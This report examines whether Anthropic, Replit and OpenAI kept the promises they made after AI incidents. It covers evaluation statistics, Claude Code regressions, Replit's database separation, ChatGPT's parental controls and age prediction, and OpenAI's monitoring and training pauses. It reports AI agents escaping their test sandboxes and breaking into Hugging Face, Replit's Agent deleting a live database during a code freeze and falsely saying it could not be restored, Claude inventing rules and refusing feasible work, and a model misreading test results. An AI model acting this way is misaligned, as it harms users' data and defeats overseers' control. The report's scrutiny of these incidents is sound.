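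Some outsiders thought Anthropic was relying on the wrong kind of test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test checks one small piece of a program against a known right answer. The shortcut for finding probable tokens is well suited to such a test, because an ordinary processor can calculate the exact answer and a single completely wrong result reveals the fault. An evaluation can detect the same fault only by its effect on an average score.

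Hearn's criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, although a unit test could also have missed a bug that depended on the debugging settings. The routing fault needed a simpler check, such as an alarm whenever a short request reached a server meant for long ones. Anthropic did add one direct check of this kind, a test for unexpected characters before each release.

### The promises of September 17, 2025

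Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that could more reliably distinguish a working version of Claude from a broken one, and that it would keep improving them. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems", the servers that handle customers' requests. It also promised tools for investigating users' complaints without sacrificing their privacy, and said that some of these tools would shorten repairs in future incidents.

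The last promise mattered because users had done much of the work of detecting the bugs. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

### How many questions a sensitive test needs

How hard it is to detect a fault depends on how far it lowers the average score. Suppose that a healthy version of Claude answers 80% of test questions correctly, and that each version answers its own random sample of questions. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (counting apparent changes in either direction) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of questions needed for each version is then roughly

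n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after the fault.

| Invented fault | Average score | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 3 points on every request | 80% → 77% | about 2,900 |
| Costs 20 points on 16% of requests | 80% → 76.8% | about 2,600 |
| Costs 20 points on 0.8% of requests | 80% → 79.84% | about 980,000 |
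| Costs 20 points, tested only on the faulty servers | 80% → 60% | about 80 |

The test needs as many as 980,000 questions because the fault lowers the average by only 0.16 points, and the number of questions grows with the square of the precision required. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the 20-point loss is a guess. But for any plausible loss, a test of the overall average would have had little chance of finding the routing fault before August 29.

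Testing each group of servers separately helps because results from healthy servers no longer dilute those from faulty ones. The tester doesn't know which group is faulty, so every group needs testing. With 125 equal groups, each handling 0.8% of requests, 80 questions per group make 10,000 in total. Testing that many groups would also produce about six false alarms by chance. A stricter threshold can cut the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it requires roughly 190 questions per group, or 24,000 in total, which is still about a fortieth of 980,000.

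The questions also have to resemble what customers ask. Servers set up for very long documents might handle those well but do badly on the short requests that reached them by mistake. One solution is to send test questions by the same route as customers' requests and record which server answers each one. Testing on production systems, as Anthropic promised to do, would make this possible, but Anthropic didn't say whether it would break down the results by server.

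A tester also needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. If their results differed on 10% of the questions, the tester would need about 870 questions, rather than 2,900, to detect the three-point fall.

### An outside tracker with 50 tasks a day

The September postmortem prompted an outside company, MarginLab, to start its own daily test of Claude Code using SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming tasks, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In January 2026, Hacker News users discussed a fall of about 4% over the previous month, in a thread mirrored on frontpage. A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier set of such tasks, objected that MarginLab seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day. He said he would have used 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day.

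He was right about the daily scores, which have a margin of error of 14 points either way with 50 tasks and a pass rate near 55%. A month of 1,500 results narrows the margin to about 2.5 points, so a monthly fall of 4 points deserves attention, although the tracker can't identify the cause.

Complaints alone are weaker evidence. In the same thread, someone who runs a consumer product built on language models wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse, even when no available measurement shows a decline. He said he had sometimes announced an improvement before it was live, and users immediately praised him for restoring the lost quality.

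### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code runs the model inside a harness, which supplies the system prompt, keeps the session history and sets how long the model should think. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes three changes to this harness that made the answers worse.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted that tradeoff. It explained the change in a message inside the program, but most users kept the new default. Nolan reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) that customers on the Pro plan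 couldn't change it in the desktop app or in Cowork, a related product. Anthropic went back to high effort on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude forget its reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session, so that Claude can look up why it made an edit. It also caches recent text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires when a session sits idle. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Their usage allowances probably also drained faster, because each deletion forced the servers to process text again.

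On April 16, alongside the new Opus 4.7 model, Anthropic added a prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and 100 words in most final answers. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

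Anthropic doesn't say how many questions that 3% is based on. When a company runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be chance.

The repair times give a rough check on the 2025 promise of faster debugging.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
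| Compiler bug, in Haiku 3.5 | August 26, 2025 | September 4 | 9 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The table shows no general improvement. The average was 16 days in 2025 and 18 in 2026, though six faults are too few for a firm comparison, and the 34 days partly reflect how long Anthropic took to change its mind about effort.

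### What users found before the admission

The most detailed outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She examined 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. She found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once. TechRadar reported that her team also had an automatic check that flagged Claude for giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. Violations rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day afterwards.

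Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed part of this. Posting as bcherny, he said Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning, which he called "a UI-only change" that didn't affect the thinking itself. If so, Laurenzo's files would contain less visible reasoning even if Claude was thinking as much as before. His objection doesn't apply to her other measures, because hiding the reasoning wouldn't make Claude read fewer files before editing.

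The decline in her data also only partly fits the April postmortem, because it starts in late February and the earliest change Anthropic lists dates from March 4. One possible cause is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 in early February that lets the model decide how much to reason. Her data come from one group of engineers, so the decline may also reflect their work becoming harder.

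Other evidence was weaker. BridgeMind, which ranks AI models, reported that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to *Mystery solved*, some researchers objected that the two tests had covered different things. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude was sloppy even at maximum effort. The lower default effort setting can't have caused that, though the discarded reasoning might have.

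Anthropic resisted the complaints until shortly before the postmortem. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on April 16, Anthropic pointed to Cherny's six-week-old post about changing the effort setting. Axios also raised the possibility that users had grown used to Claude and noticed its flaws more. By then Anthropic had fixed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, and it introduced the length limit that same day.

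### Did the 2025 promise fail?

Anthropic can fairly argue that its September promises didn't cover these faults. It promised continuous tests on its production systems and gave the load-balancing error as an example of what the tests should catch. Claude Code's harness prepares each request before it reaches the production servers, so a test that sent standard questions straight to those servers would have kept producing good scores while Claude Code was deleting its own notes.

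Anthropic also wrote in April that it was "able to immediately confirm that our API and inference layer were unaffected". The inference layer is the software that runs the model. In 2025, the company started investigating in late August and didn't announce that it had identified the root causes until September 12. Continuous testing should make a much faster answer possible, like the one in 2026, but Anthropic didn't explain how it ruled these systems out. It may have used continuous test scores, or it may have noticed that programmers who used the API without Claude Code weren't having the same trouble.

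Customers had reason to expect more, because they use the model and the harness as one product and Anthropic had counted Claude Code users among those affected in 2025. Anthropic had also promised to improve its evaluations "to keep a closer eye on model quality", and it did not limit this promise to the servers. In 2026, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first.

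The case against Anthropic is strongest on the promised debugging tools, because users of any product can complain. In April 2026, Anthropic said, in almost the same words as in September 2025, that early reports had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. If Anthropic had built the tools by then, they hadn't solved the problem they were meant to solve.

This report rates all three promises "cannot be checked". Anthropic's quick all-clear in 2026 is weak evidence that it kept its promise of continuous tests. The promise to keep improving evaluations has no end point. Anthropic may have built the debugging tools, but the repair times show no sign that they helped.

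### The promises of April 2026

The April list is more specific, and this time most of it concerns the harness.

| Promise | Whether it would have caught a fault from that spring |
|---|---|
| Run a broad set of evaluations, for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of each line | Yes, the length limit, which Anthropic found this way |
| Have more staff use exactly the version that the public uses | Uncertain, because another change hid the bug that deleted reasoning even when Anthropic tested public versions |
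| Add waiting periods, more evaluations and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | Probably the lower effort, because complaints came soon after its release |
| Improve the tool that reviews code changes, and give customers the improved version | Possibly the bug that deleted reasoning |

The evidence for the last row is a retrospective test in which, given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 missed it. A test on one known bug doesn't measure how many false alarms the tool would raise about sound code. This is the easiest item on the list to check because customers can judge the improved tool for themselves.

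Larger samples alone would not have caught the bug that deleted reasoning, because an ordinary test question doesn't leave a session idle for an hour. Anthropic needed a test that imitated users who return to idle sessions. It called such sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of his own sessions waiting and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

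The promise about waiting periods applies to "any change that could trade off against intelligence", so it depends on someone at Anthropic recognising that a change carries that risk. Its engineers intended the deletion of old reasoning to improve efficiency, and they were confident about the length limit. A rule that covered every change to the harness would leave less to their judgment.

Testing every line of a prompt also requires many answers. For a prompt with 50 separate instructions, Anthropic would need about 145,000 answers per model, at the rate calculated above, to detect a three-point loss from any one of them. Willison noted that Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% by July 2026, and he recorded the advice that long lists of prohibitions can make the newest models perform worse. Line-by-line testing could well have led to both the cut and the advice, but engineers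 might also have shortened the prompt because newer models needed fewer instructions.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) praises the list for having the level of detail the industry should aim for. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most need news during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic had started an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions and promised to repeat its updates on GitHub, but it did not promise to announce investigations when they begin.

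An early report, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, suggested that Anthropic hadn't fully withdrawn the length limit. It said a Reddit user had "independently confirmed" that instructions to be brief had survived. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", don't come from the sentence Anthropic said it had removed. They show that the prompt still asked for brevity in other ways, which is compatible with Anthropic's account.

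### Complaints since April 2026

Dylan Brown, who sells access to AI models, published the clearest claim of a new decline. He reports in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed about 65% of programming tasks for a month, then fell to about 52% over roughly a week. Given the model's release date, the drop can't have happened before late May.

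Brown's article leaves out the number of tasks per day, which is needed to judge his results. With 50 tasks, a single day at 52% would still be within the margin of error, but a whole week at that level would be very strong evidence of a decline. Checking 95 daily scores at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms. Nobody else has confirmed the decline, and Brown's business benefits when customers want to switch between models.

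Most of the other complaints describe experiences without measurements. In July, Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that Claude increasingly misread his intentions and suspected him of asking about something sinister. In September, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected Hacker News comments about the new Claude Fable 5.1, along with a complaint that an Opus model would search test results for the word "PASS" and miss the tests that had failed. The site exists to document AI's drawbacks, though it acknowledges that other users defended the models. People who dislike a new model's behaviour may be describing a choice Anthropic made in training, which a test for broken software would not detect.

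Anthropic's status reports are a poor place to look for declines in quality, because a worse answer is harder to notice than a failed request. In June, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) described about two hours in which roughly 10% of requests to some models failed. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from November 27, sounds closer to the problems of 2025, but it also concerns errors.

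Anthropic also weakened a claim it had made in both postmortems. In April it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". For two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June, it secretly limited the model's help with building advanced AI systems. The possible methods included altering users' prompts and steering the model internally. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Anthropic dropped the practice on June 10, and its representative Edwin Arbus later called it a mistake. The company now tells users when it blocks such a request.

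The company distinguishes between limiting certain abilities and deliberately doing a customer's task badly. That distinction is hard to apply when the customer doesn't know about the limit. An outside tracker could not have found such a limit from average scores, because detecting a 20-point loss on 0.03% of requests would take about 700 million questions.

That episode came up again in late November 2026, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, said Claude obstructed AI research tasks at every stage and admitted it only when challenged. Drew Breunig, another founder, replied that questioning the model proves nothing, because it almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

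Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage anyone. He attributed some of the unfinished work to excessive caution. During long tasks, he said, Claude sometimes invents rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it can do. He said the company had seen this in its own work and in other models, including Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's tests had measured a related problem. According to the Russian report, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is built on the same base as Fable 5.2, shows that the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-complexity sessions on open research questions. In repeated programming tests, the model left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, against 4% for Fable 5.1. By the formula above, reliably telling 6% from 4% takes about 1,900 sessions per model, and telling 13% from 4% takes about 150.

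These figures are the best public sign that Anthropic's evaluations have improved, because that spring Laurenzo had to use her own files to document Claude's habit of giving up early. They also show that detecting a fault doesn't oblige Anthropic to hold back the model. Later tests showed that changes to the instructions and the harness could reduce the early stopping, and the procedures Anthropic promised in April cover such changes. The promises about evaluations, staff use and gradual rollouts remain "cannot be checked", because Anthropic hasn't published what it tested before each change or how long it waited.

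Arbus asked users with unfinished tasks to send Anthropic their session numbers, which they can find by typing a command in Claude Code. Engineers can then investigate a particular failure if the user agrees, which is close to what the company promised in September 2025. This process still depends on the user noticing that something went wrong.

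## Promises to add a product feature: Replit's database separation and ChatGPT's parental controls

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a site for software businesses, was building an app over 12 days with Agent, Replit's AI programmer. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that Agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database. Agent also told him it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin then recovered it himself, according to the newsletter The Weekly Swarm.

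Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on July 20. He wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and listed what Replit was doing about it, as The Stack and NDTV report:

- automatic separation of each app's development database from its live one, "to prevent this categorically"
- staging environments, where developers can try a new version before customers see it
- a planning mode, in which users could discuss ideas with Agent without putting their code at risk
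- a one-click restore for a whole project, which he said Replit already had

Masad also said that Replit would conduct a postmortem, but he didn't promise to publish it.

### Replit's separate databases

Replit originally used one database for both the app under development and the live version, as Joe Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. A bad command from Agent during development could therefore destroy customers' data. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, which Agent could disobey. Separate databases protect customers' data even then, provided that Agent cannot write to the live one.

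Masad set no deadline, but the rollout had already begun when he posted. By July 24, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described separate databases for all new apps. Replit introduced them as a beta and planned to extend them to other users later. Replit explains in its current documentation that, for most apps, Agent can view live data only through a read replica, a copy it cannot edit.

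The separation does not fully protect live data. If Agent deletes a table or column in the development database, it is also deleted from the live one when the user publishes the app. At first, developers had to apply database changes to the live database by hand. Replit has since automated most of that work, which is convenient but makes it easier to publish a mistake without noticing. Some older apps still use Neon, Replit's previous database system, and Replit leaves it to their owners to create a separate live database.

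Replit partly kept its promise to separate development and live databases automatically. It delivered the feature within days and still offers it, but the separation isn't automatic for some older apps, and the apps at risk when Masad made the promise in July 2025 were those that already existed. Customers can check their own app by adding a harmless record in development and seeing whether it appears in the live version.

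It is harder to tell whether the deletions have stopped. At least one customer has complained, apparently after the change, that Agent deleted databases without any prompt. Another user replied that Agent should no longer be able to touch live data. The complaint doesn't make clear which kind of database the customer lost.

Restoring a live database now takes more than one click. The owner chooses a past moment or a scheduled backup, and must type "restore" to restore a backup. To return to the newer data afterwards, the owner needs help from Replit's support staff. The extra steps are sensible, because a careless restore can do damage too. But they wouldn't have solved Lemkin's problem, which was that Agent told him he couldn't restore anything. SaaStr blames this on Agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation about backups.

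Masad's other promises had weaker wording. He said staging was "in the works" and that Replit was "actively working on" the planning mode. He gave no date for either, so customers could not say that either was late.

### ChatGPT's parental controls

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him on methods of self-harm. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on August 26, OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer OpenAI had trained it not to give.

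OpenAI said then that parental controls would come "soon". On September 2, it promised four of them "within the next month" (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). It launched them on September 29, three days before the deadline (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

| Promised on September 2 | Delivered on September 29 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A link between a parent's account and a teenager's | A link that starts when one invites and the other accepts | Kept |
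| Age-appropriate rules for ChatGPT's answers, on by default | Extra content limits on linked accounts, which only the parent can turn off | Kept |
| Control over features, including memory and chat history | Switches for memory, voice and images, but none for chat history | Partly kept |
| Alerts when the system detects acute distress | Alerts by email, text message and phone notification, after a human review | Kept |

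OpenAI also added two controls that it hadn't promised: quiet hours, when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, and a way to keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. About a year later, OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* still didn't list the switch for chat history. OpenAI may have used the term "chat history" to mean only ChatGPT's use of old chats as memory, which the memory switch could cover.

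OpenAI promised to notify parents when "the system detects" distress, so a crisis the system misses doesn't break the promise as worded. But a parent reading it would reasonably expect the system to detect most crises, and only a test can show whether it does.

OpenAI made a looser promise about long conversations, saying that it was strengthening the safeguards "so they remain reliable". In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported up to 50% better performance on suicide and self-harm in long test conversations. This is evidence that OpenAI worked on the problem. But the figure is only a relative gain, like OpenAI's sycophancy percentages, and OpenAI never defined "reliable", so the verdict on this promise is "cannot be checked".

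### Early tests of the controls

In a column published in Greek as LiFO's *ChatGPT*, a father describes how he got around ChatGPT's parental controls within days of their launch. It took him five minutes to log out and make a new account on the same computer. The switch for images didn't always work, and an alert about a dangerous conversation reached him 24 hours later. Experts told Consumer Reports that teenagers could also use ChatGPT without logging in.

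That November, Lyonne Zhu tested the feature for the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, using a simulated teenager's account. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, she found risky content and delays before restrictions took effect. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) quotes the institute's testers as calling the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content".

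OpenAI changed several things these testers had criticised, though it didn't say it was responding to them. The father had objected that OpenAI could train its models on teenagers' chats by default, and the later help page lists that setting as off. Age prediction, which arrived in January 2026, can apply some protections to an account that a teenager opens without telling a parent. In August 2026 OpenAI combined these protections in a version called ChatGPT for Teens, added alerts about eating disorders and began publishing test results for under-18s, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Teenagers can still unlink their accounts, but their parents get a notice.

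### The October 2026 test

Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, ran the largest outside test. It had advised OpenAI on the original controls and called them "a good starting point". Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, using accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, and consulted child psychiatrists and a paediatrician about the answers.

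Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said that its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the situations where the experts thought it should. Referrals to crisis hotlines became less common after the August launch, according to Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?*.

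The alerts performed poorly in testing. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Only older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations triggered alerts.

KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the method. A spokesperson said that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

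OpenAI's objection is a good reason to disregard results from accounts whose links weren't active yet, but it doesn't explain why the other accounts produced no alerts. Some of the missing alerts could have been late, since an hour is a short test for a system in which people review each case before anyone contacts a parent. The father's alert in 2025 took a day. But a day's delay is a serious fault in a warning about acute distress, and the help page didn't tell parents that alerts might not work for the first few hours.

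Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* notes that Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the test, receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates. This funding is less of a concern here because the verdict was unfavourable.

### From a delivered alert to a warned parent

An alert helps only if several things go right in turn. The teenager's account must be linked, the system must notice the danger, a reviewer must agree, and the message must arrive in time. Suppose that 30% of teenagers have linked accounts, the system notices 80% of crises on those accounts, reviewers confirm 90% of those and 90% of the alerts arrive in time. The share of crises in which a parent gets a useful warning is then

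0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.19

Perfect detection would raise this only to 24%, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 39%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the controls but didn't say how many accounts were linked. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the content protections in ChatGPT for Teens, but nobody receives an alert about them.

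Even a count of alerts wouldn't show how much harm they prevent. To measure that, researchers would have to find out what parents did after an alert and compare those cases with similar ones without one. They would also need to count false alarms, since a parent who has received several may ignore the next alert. Replit's problem is simpler, because a database that Agent can't write to is safe from Agent's commands even if no one is paying attention.

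### Age prediction

OpenAI announced on September 16, 2025 that it was building a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* pointed out that OpenAI gave no delivery date. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was building the system "over the coming months". The rollout began on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow. The system bases its estimate on how old the account is, when and how someone uses it, and the user's stated age. Adults it wrongly classifies as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

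OpenAI kept its promise to build the age-detection system, but the system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it classified about 12% of minors as adults and that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate applied to all of them, 12 million minors would be getting the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. ChatGPT has roughly 800 million adult users a week, so for every 1% of them the system misclassifies, another 8 million people have to prove their age. OpenAI can adjust the system to catch more teenagers, but then more adults will have to send selfies.

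OpenAI had also promised to apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age. In the October 2026 test, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even after testers repeatedly said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. That looks bad for OpenAI, although new accounts provide little history for predicting age, and predictions can change over time. The verdict is "cannot be checked", because only OpenAI can see how sure its system was of the users' ages.

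### Deadlines and speed

| Feature | Date first announced | Deadline | Delivered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's separate databases | July 20, 2025 | None | In beta by July 24, 2025 | 4 at most |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | August 26, 2025 | October 2, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 34 |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | September 16, 2025 | None | From January 20, 2026 | 126 |
| Trusted contact in ChatGPT | August 26, 2025 | None | From May 7, 2026, for adults only | 254 |

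A trusted contact is someone ChatGPT can notify if a user seems to be in danger. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature, which is limited to adults. This limit broke no promise, because in August 2025 OpenAI was only "exploring" the idea for teenagers and "considering" a similar feature for users in general.

Replit delivered fastest and had set no deadline, and OpenAI had started building family features months before it set one, so the dates don't show that deadlines make companies deliver. OpenAI could probably name a date because the work was nearly done. Companies may also finish features because they serve another purpose. OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content when it launched age prediction, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), so it had a commercial reason to tell adults from children.

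Features also seem easier to finish than procedures. A team can add a switch and be done, but reviewing every prompt change or testing every release takes work for as long as the product exists. Parental alerts need both kinds of work. OpenAI could launch the alert system in a month, but it has to keep detecting new ways of expressing distress and keep enough reviewers on duty.

The deadline made OpenAI's promise easier to check, because by October 3, 2025 anyone could see whether the controls had arrived. If OpenAI had also set a deadline for publishing how many simulated crises led to an alert within an hour, parents could have judged whether the controls worked. Common Sense Media now wants independent tests before OpenAI markets such features to teenagers again.

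## Promises made after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins by its own models, and both companies announced changes. These changes are harder to check than parental controls because they concern models that the public can't use yet. Only the companies' staff and invited guests can see whether anything is different.

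### Eleven days in July

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which use tools and work through a task on their own, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were not allowed to leave their isolated environment. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, that the agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, while trying to solve the test.

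Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, 11 days after the agents got out. On July 20 it linked that activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 it told the public.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged one of the cyber tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7, one day before agents reached the internet again.

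An alarm did go off in June, so more alarms would have solved only part of the problem, because someone also had to be willing to stop the test.

### OpenAI's plan of August 26

OpenAI's plan is to contain the models, monitor them, train them to behave better, and respond faster when something goes wrong. Much of the plan appears under the label "Changes made", but the text there often describes unfinished work. For instance, OpenAI "is developing" a tool for shutting down tests across the company. It gives no completion date for any part of the plan.

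The promises about monitoring are the most specific. OpenAI uses software to read a model's written reasoning and check its actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. It had mostly applied this monitoring to employees' use of coding agents and much less to research. It now aimed to cover every task in which a model has tools. In a post on August 18, OpenAI had already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

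OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to prove the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. That adds up to about an hour, compared with 11 days in July. But the hour is counted from when the software flags a problem, so the target doesn't limit how long a model could misbehave unnoticed.

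The rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring. In June, the staff investigated the alarm, traced it to a real test and let the test run. The alarm wasn't false, so the new rule would have required them to stop the test.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a test on one known case, like Anthropic's trial of its code-review tool on a bug the company had already found. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the monitoring raises.

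OpenAI already had evidence that this kind of monitoring was useful. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it linked its agents to the attack, describes an earlier episode in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI cut off employees' access to the model and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring some of that access.

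### The first pause in training

After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, so the company was at least partly carrying out an older promise. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

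Eight days after that remark, OpenAI presented its plan as a way to prevent similar incidents. It is fair to judge the plan by that aim, even though the remark might seem to mean that the safeguards don't count as promises made after an incident.

OpenAI held back its larger training runs for more than two weeks, and on September 1 it was still holding back some small experimental ones. That day it wrote that its responsibility for future models required "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient", a commitment that was tested less than three weeks later.

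### The escape of September 20

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and contacted another company's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI called this the first security incident of its kind since July. The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run under new security requirements.

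This was a much milder recurrence. The August plan was meant to keep models in training off the internet, but one reached it anyway. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error and reports that OpenAI contained it. But *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, from the Russian technology site The Geek, reports that OpenAI never established the exact route. If so, OpenAI couldn't be sure it had closed that route and had good reason to look for a broader remedy.

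OpenAI partly kept its promise of containment. In August, it wrote that even if an attacker took over a whole group of machines, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward". That month, following the Hugging Face attack, it cut many of its training systems' connections but kept some for routine jobs such as logging. When it later set its own agents to attack the system, they found weaknesses "in almost every one of these services", as quoted by Business Standard. The escape alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but the protection it had described wasn't in place by September 20.

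### Eleven days without training

OpenAI announced a second pause and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It also said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

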